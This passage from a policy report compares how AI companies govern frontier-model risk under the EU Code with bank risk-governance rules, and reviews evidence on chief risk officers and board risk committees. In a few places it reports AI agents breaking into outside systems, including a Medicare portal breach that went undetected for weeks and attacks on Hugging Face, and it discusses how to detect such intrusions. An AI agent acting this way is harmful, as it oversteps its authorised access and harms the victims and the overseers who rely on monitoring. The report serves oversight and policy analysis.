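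Without such a request, though, Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the public version of the report omits information that matters for judging the risk and the report covers a model that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described outside review as applying to Risk Reports in general, which is broader than the commitment.

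Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This is the compliance audit described earlier, which the laboratory with the two-day test would pass. The company also reviews its own implementation of the policy, but the policy does not assign that review to an internal audit team or anyone else independent of the executives.

Anthropic must show each unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice that the public version leaves out something important. The Code has no equivalent check. Staff can report violations anonymously and choose between recipients, who must include a board member when the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all reported violations and prompt notice of any that involve a material safety risk, but only once the company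 has investigated and substantiated them.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties. This second document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of the framework the Code requires.

OpenAI's main advisory body is the Safety Advisory Group. According to SaferAI's description of the 2025 text, the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group. Above them, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and reverse leadership's decisions.

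In one respect, this structure is closer than Anthropic's to the Code's standard arrangement, because the advisers and the decision-makers are different people. In the disputed launch, the group could recommend a longer test, the executives could overrule it, and the directors could overrule the executives. The last step depends on the directors learning about the dispute in time. The committee has "visibility into processes" and may ask for reports, but a rule requiring someone to inform it, like the invented laboratory's, would be more useful.

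In the odder EU arrangement, OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the company's systemic-risk models, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". The Code allows a company to adapt its structure, so this may well comply. But the published framework does not explain how the Irish directors would stop a launch that OpenAI's US leadership had approved, or whether they would see the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A parent company also usually appoints its subsidiary's directors.

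The governance framework mentions a chief compliance officer, a head of preparedness and several other senior people only as those who may propose changes to the text. It does not make any of them responsible for monitoring systemic risk independently of research and product. It mentions legal and compliance reviews and outside security audits, but not an internal audit department. It refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on deployment decisions. The full version that the AI Office receives may fill some of these gaps.

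### Where the bodies fit

The table sorts these bodies by the Code's four responsibilities. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI reflect what SaferAI found in their 2025 frameworks, and those companies may have created or documented other roles since.

| Company | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer, who also decides | Yearly outside review of procedures |
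| OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | Safety and Security Committee; board of OpenAI Ireland | Leadership | Safety Advisory Group; legal and compliance reviews | Outside security audits; no internal audit found |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Unnamed governance bodies | No clear owner found | No risk officer found | Governance reviews by unnamed reviewers |
| Microsoft (2025) | No board committee found | Designated senior executives | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with unclear duties | Internal audit, with unclear scope |
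| Meta (2025) | No board committee found | A leadership team | No risk officer found | No internal audit found |
| xAI (2025) | No board committee found | Partly assigned | No risk officer found | The company's own reviews |

The gaps for Google, Microsoft and Meta are probably more in their documents than in their organisations. All three are large listed companies with auditors and board committees for their financial affairs, but their 2025 frameworks mostly fail to establish whether these auditors and committees have any authority over a dangerous model.

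Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up the top level of the Code's scheme, oversight, better than the levels below it. Their oversight bodies are named and have powers, but it is harder to identify who would give those bodies independent information.

### Promises that became weaker

Anthropic made the best-known retreat. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required stronger safeguards at each step up in capability, and the company described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Even then, the policy allowed for delay if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, provided it reduced the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

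The February 2026 rewrite replaced the general pledge with conditional ones. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, is handling the risk well and Anthropic is not yet doing as well. Neither promise covers the case where competitors are close behind and careless, which seems the most likely one in a tight race. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

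Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, Anthropic also complained that governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety.

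The argument has some merit, but every developer in a close race can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. But he credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance.

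The Code limits how far this retreat can go. Anthropic has signed it, so if the company's criterion for acceptable risk amounted to "no worse than the others", it would have to defend that criterion to the AI Office.

Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their frameworks with less explanation. SaferAI compared successive versions and found that:

- Google DeepMind had named three councils that took part in governance, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function";
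- it replaced a threshold for AI research at twice the historical rate of progress with the word "substantially";
- it began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks to justify a launch;
- xAI changed many promises from "would" to "may", and dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards;
- xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Grok 4, which it had released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

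A company can simplify a document without weakening its practices, and some of the old thresholds may have been poor. But neither company clearly explained these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies were applying what they had learned or backing away from their commitments. The removal of the three councils is the hardest change to attribute to new scientific knowledge, because readers of the later version no longer know whom to ask about a decision.

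Both explanations seem partly right in a smaller case at Anthropic. In 2024, the company admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety buffer its policy required. It then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse and that nobody could yet predict the buffer with confidence. These reasons are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself, but it also changed the rules it had failed to meet.

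### What changed after the summer of 2026

The OpenAI and Anthropic documents described above took effect before the public learned of the year's break-ins. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect three days before agents attacked Hugging Face, so it cannot contain lessons from that incident. The Trust's new powers also predate the incidents.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had argued that it could not promise to stop on its own. The pause is consistent with that position because Anthropic had remained free to stop whenever it chose. It suggests that a company can be more cautious than its policy requires.

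However, the decision still rests with the executives who imposed the pause, and they can presumably lift it. A pause in general release also need not stop the company from using the models internally, where several of the summer's incidents began. A promise to pause under stated conditions would be more useful to outsiders than a pause whose start and end they could not predict.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators, who could change reporting lines if they can take concerns directly to the directors but would otherwise mainly add staff. OpenAI has also promised to notify victims of its agents immediately. This changes what the company tells outsiders, but it would change authority inside the company only if the security team could send the warning without waiting for an executive's approval.

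The White House accord could have a larger effect. Its independent board committee would probably change little at OpenAI, which already has one, though OpenAI's committee would gain reports from an internal team and an outside auditor. At Google, Meta and xAI, whose 2025 frameworks described no such committee for AI risk, it could give directors a formal role in these decisions for the first time. The companies have to show that the committee meets and that it can block a decision.

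Commercial pressure on Anthropic is growing. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company has filed the registration document that American companies need before selling shares to the public. After a listing, pausing a release could cost many more shareholders money, and the Trust's approval rights may become more necessary but harder to use. Mowshowitz considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate.

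### A young field, or discretion where it matters?

The low scores may reflect how young the field is. Anthropic published the first version of its policy only in September 2023, and nobody has a proven method for estimating the chance that a model will escape control. This fits SaferAI's results on risk analysis, where combining the best practices of all twelve companies would yield a score of only 39%.

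Inexperience explains the governance results much less well. A company that combined the group's best practices would score 75% on governance, so most of what SaferAI looked for already exists somewhere in the group. Risk officers, board committees and internal auditors are also long-established. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI on governance, though the older companies should have done best if inexperience were the main obstacle. SaferAI suggests that the older companies may not have carried their existing practices over into these documents. It also warns that ambitious promises are easier to make for companies that are not at the frontier, which may inflate G42's score and the combined score.

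The other explanation is that companies have kept discretion over the decisions that could cost them most. The frameworks tend to specify who writes a report without making clear what would oblige the company to stop. Most use wording such as "may consider" when they describe a pause, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. At Anthropic and OpenAI, executives normally make the final decision unless the directors intervene.

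Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and deals with its statutory duties in separate documents. OpenAI's governance framework covers "baseline legal requirements", and OpenAI (2026) says its practices that go beyond the law belong to the Preparedness Framework. Since California can penalise a company for breaking its statutory framework, it makes sense to keep more ambitious promises out of it. But OpenAI's legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for deployment governance, and a regulator could argue that this makes the Preparedness Framework part of what the company has promised under the statute.

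Some of this discretion is worth having. Anthropic's old buffer shows that a precise rule can prove unworkable, and a company required to follow it exactly might have spent its time on the wrong tests. The new approach of setting public goals and reporting on them can also produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that by October the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic both set this goal and judged that it had met it.

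Inexperience is therefore a fair defence of vague risk limits and changing tests, but a poor one for being vague about who has authority. Even without better science, a company can promise that its directors will hear every serious safety objection before a launch, and that the person who raises it will not report to the person who wants to launch.

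## How do banks have to govern risk, and how close are the AI duties?

Bank rules settle many questions about authority that AI companies' frameworks leave vague. They cover who appoints and dismisses the chief risk officer, whether that officer can speak to the directors privately, and who must be told when a trader takes more risk than the board allowed. The Code provides for most of the same roles but has far fewer rules to protect the people who hold them.

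### Which bank rules apply in late 2026?

The main international text is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which the Committee still listed as current in July 2026. The Committee is merging it into a much shorter collection of all its guidance and took comments on a draft until 26 June. The Basel Committee (2026) said it did not intend the merger to add new expectations. The Basel provisions below come from the draft's governance chapter, *Corporate governance* (2026).

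The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so its principles bind a bank only when a country adopts them. Bahrain's central bank adopted them almost word for word. The Basel text says that a bank "should" publicly disclose the removal of its chief risk officer, and the CBB (2018) rulebook says that it "must".

In the EU, the capital requirements directive requires member states to write such rules into national law. Significant banks need a risk committee of non-executive directors, and no bank may remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board's supervisory side. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, sets out the details in guidelines. A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on revised guidelines on internal governance under CRD VI* (2025) reports that the agency began consulting on a new version in August 2025. Among other changes, the new version would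 require a written statement of duties for each director, senior manager and holder of a key function. It updates guidelines from 2021, according to Management Solutions' *Guidelines on internal governance*.

American rules come from several agencies. The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires large bank holding companies to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer who reports to both that committee and the chief executive. The regulation is part of the enhanced standards, which apply to certain firms with at least $100 billion in assets, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*.

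The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has its own "heightened standards", which call for a written risk governance framework, a statement of risk appetite, three lines of defence and a board that oversees them all. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold for these standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion (OCC, 2025). That would reduce the number of banking organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) reports a fall from 38 to eight, based on individual banks.

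The OCC thinks such prescriptive rules may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks, though it expects other banks to keep managing risk robustly. This argument against detailed rules is weaker for AI companies, because the Code's safety commitments already apply to only a handful of them.

Examiners also have less freedom to criticise weak governance. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"* (2026) explains the new rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have worked under since 2 November 2026. An examiner can formally demand a correction only if the bank has broken a banking law, or if it has departed from generally accepted standards of prudence in a way that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. The examiner does not have to show harm when the bank has broken a law. Lesser weaknesses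 lead only to informal feedback, which the bank does not have to pass on to its board. The Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, describes the aim as focusing examiners on material financial risks.

If a bank's risk officer has the right title and reporting line but no real influence, an American examiner would now have to explain how this could cause the bank serious financial losses. The AI Office has a similar problem when it must connect a governance lapse to one of the four duties in Article 55.

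### The posts and what protects them

Under the Basel principles, the board has ultimate responsibility for a bank's risks. Systemically important banks should have a risk committee separate from the audit committee, and the principles strongly recommend one for other banks, depending on their size and risk. Most of the committee's members should be independent. Its chair should also be independent and may not chair the board or any other committee.

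The board works with the chief risk officer and senior managers to set the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the bank decides in advance to accept. This must stay within the bank's risk capacity, the most risk it could bear given its capital, controls and regulations. A bank that could lose $3 billion before it ran into trouble might decide to put only $1 billion at risk. The written statement of risk appetite includes figures, often relative to earnings or capital, and descriptions of risks that are harder to measure, such as misconduct or damage to the bank's reputation. The chief risk officer turns the statement into limits for each part of the business.

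The officer should have no other executive job. The Basel text calls holding a second one "dual hatting" and accepts it only where it is unavoidable, as in small banks. The officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, have unrestricted access to them, and be able to meet them without the executive directors present. The board or the committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, an official summary of the 2015 text, also includes the rule on appointment and dismissal. A bank that removes the officer should announce it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

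These rules would help the head of safety in the laboratory without a chief risk officer. His superior could no longer set his pay and budget, and he could tell the directors about his doubts without her permission. If the company then dismissed him, it would have to explain the dismissal to a regulator, which could also ask him for his account.

Bank practice also suggests a way to address a conflict in the role of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions about models and might later have to criticise those decisions. Chief risk officers who sit on a bank's lending committee have the same conflict. According to the Basel text, some banks have found it better to let the officer veto a loan but not approve one. Someone else is then responsible for the decision to lend.

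The second line also includes a compliance function, which checks whether the bank follows laws and its own policies. At an AI company, the risk officer would ask whether the pathogen filter is good enough, and the compliance team would ask whether the Model Report reached the AI Office on time. Internal audit examines both the risk and compliance functions. The board or its audit committee selects, oversees and, if necessary, dismisses the head of internal audit. The auditors can see any record, including the minutes of every decision-making body.

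One Basel provision covers a situation especially similar to a model launch. When a bank wants to offer a new product, it should assess the risks under various scenarios and check whether its controls and expertise are adequate. If they aren't, it should delay the product until they are. The Code likewise forbids a company to proceed before it has found a model's risks acceptable.

### A limit breach on the bond desk

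Suppose a bank's board accepts a one-day trading loss of up to $60 million, measured as the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Traders call this measure value at risk. The chief risk officer divides the total among the trading desks and gives the government bond desk $10 million, with an early warning at $9 million. (All the figures are invented.)

On Monday the desk's value at risk is $8.5 million. On Tuesday a surprising inflation report makes bond prices swing much more widely. That evening the risk team calculates a value at risk of $13 million for the same bonds, which puts the desk 30% over its limit.

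The alert goes to the head of the desk and to the chief risk officer. The head of the desk can sell bonds or ask for a temporary exception. She asks for five days, because selling quickly in an unsettled market would bring poor prices. Under this bank's rules the chief risk officer may grant up to three days, and he grants three on condition that value at risk doesn't rise above $13 million. He then has to tell the board, because the Basel principles require the risk function to report material exceptions and monitor them until they end. By Thursday the traders have sold a quarter of the bonds, and value at risk has fallen to $9.75 million, back within the limit but still above the early-warning level.

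The board's risk committee receives a report on the breach, its cause and the plan for dealing with it. A director might ask whether other desks hold similar bonds, or whether $10 million was a sensible limit. Internal auditors can later compare the times of the alert and the exception. The bank's supervisor should also hear of such cases, since supervisors should regularly discuss limit breaches with banks under the risk appetite principles of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). If a trader had hidden the bonds to avoid the alert, the bank's framework should provide for disciplinary action.

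In this example, the board sets the total, the risk team measures the risk, and the traders must stay within the limit. The disputed pathogen launch lacked this separation of roles because the head of product could argue for a smaller safety margin after seeing the test result. The equivalent at a bank would be letting the head of the bond desk help choose the value-at-risk formula on Tuesday evening. An AI company could set the margin before the test and treat any smaller one as an exception that must be reported to the directors. The Code allows this but doesn't require it.

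### Checking the tools that measure risk

The $13 million is an estimate, and the formula behind it could be wrong. Banks manage that risk through a separate discipline called model risk management. A "model" here is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC in 2011 and known as SR 11-7, warned banks about losses from models that are incorrect or misused. It shaped model risk management until 17 April 2026, when the American agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

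A bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, including enough information to understand their individual and combined risks. The combined risk matters because several models may share a mistaken assumption. If the AI laboratory used two-day tests for biological, cyber and manipulation risks, one misjudgement about how long an attacker would persist could distort all three results.

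Validation comes next, generally before the first use. It has three parts:

- conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data make sense for the purpose;
- outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what later happened;
- ongoing monitoring, to see whether the model still works when products, customers or markets change.

A bank can compare its value-at-risk estimates with a year of actual results. Over about 250 trading days, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three days. If they exceeded it on ten or more, the formula behind the estimate would almost certainly be too optimistic, since an accurate formula would produce so many in fewer than one year out of 1,000.

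The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to judge it objectively, and enough standing in the organisation to get it fixed. In the laboratory without a chief risk officer, the head of safety had the expertise but lacked the independence and the standing.

An AI company that adopted this practice would have to validate both the AI model, which evaluators already test, and the test itself. The test would need validating because it also turns data (how many tasks the participants complete) into an estimate that the company relies on (how dangerous the model is). A validator would ask whether two days were long enough, as an adequacy reviewer would. The Code's outside evaluators could raise this question, but nobody has the specific job of challenging the company's own tests.

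SR 11-7 gave a bank's control staff the authority to restrict the use of a model. The replacement drops that wording and mentions limits on use mainly for cases where a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete. Its standard for validation is rigour rather than the validators' place in the organisation chart. An expert reviewer who isn't independent may do better work than an independent one who doesn't understand the model. But a reviewer whose findings would delay a profitable product also needs some protection, and the organisation chart is one of the few things an outsider can check.

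The new guidance is also weaker because banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the 2011 text. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a legal violation or an unsafe practice. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", though the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. So in the United States, the bank practice closest to AI evaluation doesn't yet cover the kind of model that AI companies sell to banks.

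The British equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, has not changed in the same way. It has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It covers model inventories, governance, development and independent validation, as well as the measures a bank takes when a model performs badly, which can include restricting its use. The regulator also expects a senior manager to be responsible for the whole framework.

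### The bank rules and the Code compared

| | Banks (Basel principles unless stated) | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | Expected at systemically important banks; EU and American law require one at large banks | Part of the standard arrangement; another independent body will do |
| Chief risk officer | Expected at large, complex and internationally active banks | Part of the standard arrangement |
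| Other jobs the officer may hold | None, except where unavoidable | Any that does not involve running research, product development or similar business |
| Access to directors | Direct reporting line and private meetings | Not mentioned |
| Dismissal of the officer | Board approval, public disclosure and a discussion with the supervisor | Not mentioned |
| Compliance function | Independent, with access to the board | Not mentioned |
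| Internal audit | Independent of management; the board selects its head | A function or equivalent; independence not mentioned |
| Who approves how much risk to accept | The board | Whoever the company's own procedures name |
| Unit of the limits | Mostly money | Mostly what a model can do |
| When risk exceeds the limit | Reduce it or grant an exception, and tell the board | Fix it before proceeding; no general duty to tell the board |
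| Check on measuring methods | Independent validation, generally before first use | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |

The posts in the first two rows look similar but differ in legal status. A large American bank holding company without a chief risk officer would break Regulation YY, and its supervisor would not have to show that this had caused any problem. An AI company without one would lose the presumption that it has met Measure 8.1, but could still defend whatever it had instead. That flexibility may be useful while nobody knows which structure suits an AI company best. However, it means the regulator has to judge whether the alternative is good enough instead of just checking whether the post exists, and a well-advised company has the advantage when the argument is over a matter of opinion.

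The third row shows a gap in the Code. An AI company's chief financial officer runs neither research nor product development, and so could apparently also serve as its chief risk officer. That person would judge whether a launch was safe while answering to investors for its revenue. The Basel text lists the chief financial officer among those who should not also be chief risk officer. An AI company with thousands of employees can afford a separate risk officer as easily as a bank can.

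The rows on access and dismissal matter more than the job title. The directors can do little about an objection if they hear of it only when the chief executive chooses to pass it on, and an officer who can be dismissed overnight has a reason to object quietly. These protections cost almost nothing, need no advance in AI testing, and do not delay a launch to which nobody objects. They also do not depend on what kind of risk the company runs. It is hard to find a good reason for leaving them out of the Code, except perhaps that its drafters wanted to keep the text short.

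Even so, they would not fully solve the problem of a founder who controls the shareholders' votes, because that founder could replace the directors with ones who will approve the dismissal. But the founder would have to announce the dismissal and explain it to the regulator, which is more than the Code requires.

The board's approval of risk appetite is harder to transfer to AI companies. When a bank's directors decide to put $1 billion at risk, the first losses fall on shareholders, who can replace the directors. If an AI company's directors accepted a small yearly chance of a deadly attack, most of the possible victims would be people who had never bought a share or used the product. Board approval would still be better than a decision by the head of product because it would show who was responsible, but it would not give the directors any right to accept the risk on the public's behalf.

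Bank rules are also relevant to OpenAI's arrangement in Ireland, where a subsidiary provides the models and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Under the Basel principles, a parent company should set policy for the whole group, but a subsidiary's board should adjust that policy where it conflicts with local law. Banking groups should have risk officers in their subsidiaries as well as one for the group. The OCC's standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) generally let a bank rely on its parent's framework if the bank holds at least 95% of the group's assets. Otherwise the bank normally needs its own framework, unless it can show that its risk profile is substantially the same as its parent's.

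OpenAI could argue that the Irish company and its parent have the same risk profile, since the model is the same in Europe and the United States. It would then make sense for them to share a framework. But the Irish directors would still need their own source of information and the power to keep a model off the European market.

### Why banks can set limits in money

Banks can measure many of their risks because small losses are frequent. Suppose a bank has 50,000 mortgages of $300,000 each. In an average year, 1% of the borrowers default, and the bank loses 20% of each defaulted loan. Its expected yearly loss is 500 defaults times $60,000, or $30 million. After 20 years it has data on a million loan-years and about 10,000 defaults, enough to find out which borrowers default more often and how much losses rise in a recession. It can then set a limit, for example by refusing any type of mortgage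 with an expected loss above 0.3% a year, and later check whether it worked.

AI companies have nothing like this for the worst risks. Suppose three years pass without a mass-casualty attack in which an AI model helped. If the yearly rate stayed constant and there were no other evidence, this record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about one attack a year. Ruling out a rate above one attack in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without an attack. The rate also does not stay constant, because a new major model appears every few months, so the record of older models becomes less and less useful for estimating the risk from the next one.

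A capability tier doesn't require this record, but it also doesn't measure how likely the harm is. Two models could both score 44% while one was available to a few vetted laboratories and the other to a hundred million people. The bank's limit would distinguish between them because it depends on how much is at stake as well as how often things go wrong. Both models would fall in the same capability tier, so the company has to account for the difference when it chooses safeguards.

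The contrast is less sharp for the largest losses. Banks have few examples of a severe financial crisis, and data from ordinary years can mislead them about one. The Basel principles therefore tell banks not to let models replace judgement. They also call for stress tests, in which a bank works out what it would lose under bad conditions. They suggest reverse stress tests too, which start from a disastrous result and look for ways it could happen. An AI company could run a reverse stress test without any loss data. It would assume that someone had carried out an attack with its model's help, then ask which tests must have been wrong, which filters must have failed and who would have noticed.

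Companies also have data on smaller failures, including how often people get past a filter, how long staff take to respond to an alert, and how often an agent enters a system it was told to stay out of. They could set limits on these measures now and handle a breach much as the bank handled the one on its bond desk. For example, a laboratory that runs ten million agent tests a week might accept no more than ten unauthorised connections a week. An eleventh would trigger a report to the chief risk officer, who could either pause the tests or let them continue for a few days and tell the directors why. The limit of ten would be arbitrary, as any first limit is, but the company could revise it as it learned which connections had led to real harm.

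But such a limit covers only the failures that the company detects. A bank can't avoid discovering most of its losses, because borrowers stop paying and traders' positions have a market price every evening. OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. A dashboard of known break-ins would have shown zero throughout, so a company that set such a limit would also have to measure how many break-ins its monitoring misses, for instance by staging some itself.

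## Did this kind of governance make banks safer?

Bank rules are a good model for AI companies only if they reduced risk at banks. The evidence that they did is mixed. Banks with more powerful risk officers and more active risk committees tended to do better in the 2008 financial crisis. But when American law later required other banks to create these posts and committees, researchers found no clear benefit.

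### Stronger risk management and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They rated each company every year on six points:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that officer was an executive;
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives;
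- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether the committee met more often than average.

They combined these into an index and compared it with each bank's tail risk in the following year, from 1995 to 2010. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 12 days a year. For the average bank, this was 4.7%. If a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method, which means an average fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%.

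The same difference in the pre-crisis index was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and banks with a higher index had fewer bad loans. It is less clear how the risk officers achieved this. Banks with stronger risk management seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but that result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the biggest banks' disproportionately large holdings.

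Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined who banks' chief risk officers reported to. They started with 372 American banks but had the necessary details for only 85, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive had returns 28 to 37 points lower.

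These effects are very large, but only seven of the banks had a chief risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. A few lucky or unlucky banks could account for much of the difference. Across all 372 banks, having the chief risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference.

Among the 85 banks, those with a risk committee did worse unless it met often. The estimates imply that a committee needed six or seven meetings a year to make up for the disadvantage of having one, and the average was about four. A committee is unlikely to do harm merely by existing, so banks that already expected trouble may have been more likely to set one up.

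General measures of good governance did not reliably help either. Aebi and colleagues cite Erkens, Hung and Matos, who studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse returns during the crisis. They also cite Minton and colleagues, who found that American banks with more financial experts on the board took more risk and did worse in the crisis. But *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau and Thum, 2024) reports that German banks with more competent supervisory boards had smaller crisis losses. A possible explanation is that expert directors are better at pursuing whatever shareholders want, and before 2007 many shareholders wanted growth.

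### Did the risk officers cause the difference?

The main weakness of these studies is that banks choose their own risk officers. A cautious bank may hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, and the officer would then get credit for caution the bank already had.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 cautious banks lose 2% in a crisis and 50 bold ones lose 6%. Suppose also that risk officers have no effect, but most cautious banks have a powerful one and most bold banks don't.

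| | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful risk officer | 40 | 10 | 2.8% |
| No powerful risk officer | 10 | 40 | 5.2% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that powerful risk officers cut losses almost in half.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because a bank that plans to take large risks has a greater need for a strong risk officer. This would make good officers look less effective than they are. To test which kind of bank was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks that suffered most had weaker risk management in later years and did not strengthen it more than others. This fits the idea that each bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, which shapes both its lending and its choice of risk officer.

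Ellul and Yerramilli tried to remove this bias by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which takes out any attitude that never changes. This produced their largest estimate, the 13.2%. But a bank might become more cautious and then both hire a stronger risk officer and cut its risks. So they also predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, which a change in one bank's attitude should not affect. The link with lower tail risk remained. They conclude only that changing attitudes cannot be the whole explanation, and that the effects of attitudes and risk management are very difficult to separate.

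### What happened when the law required the posts

A law that forces banks to appoint risk officers offers a better test, because the banks it covers must have one regardless of how cautious they are. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led to such a requirement. Banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared 14 banks that had no risk committee when the law passed with 38 that already had one. The recovery from the crisis and the rest of the new law affected both groups, so a larger fall in risk among the 14 would suggest that the new committees had helped. Share price volatility fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A second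 test compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it and also found no significant effect.

In the first comparison, volatility at banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up higher, relative to the comparison group, by 23% of the typical level. But there were only four such banks, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. Volatility had risen more at the comparison banks during the crisis, so it had further to fall afterwards, which may have made the four banks look worse than they were. Balasubramanyan and colleagues explained in 2023 that too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to use the second test. The published version of the study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reports no evidence that either the committee or the officer had a causal effect.

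In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) found that banks legally required to set up a risk committee did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially if its members had expertise in risk. This could be because cautious banks choose to have committees and the committees themselves do little, or because the voluntary committees had real influence and the compulsory ones didn't.

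The researchers also interviewed risk committee chairs (20 interviews, according to the 2021 version of the paper) and concluded that the committees actively monitor management, although tasks required by regulators leave them less time to do so. Committee chairs have an obvious reason to describe their committees as active. The paper discloses that one of its authors chairs a bank's board and another consults for financial institutions.

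These results suggest that a mandate alone shouldn't be expected to do much. They are weaker evidence against risk officers and committees themselves, because a study with 14 banks could miss a modest benefit. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also couldn't observe whether a new chief risk officer really reported to the directors or whether the committee's members understood risk management, and they suggest that some banks may have created the posts without giving them any power.

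### Can a risk officer increase risk?

More worryingly, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that regulators were concerned about. They studied the 157 largest banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

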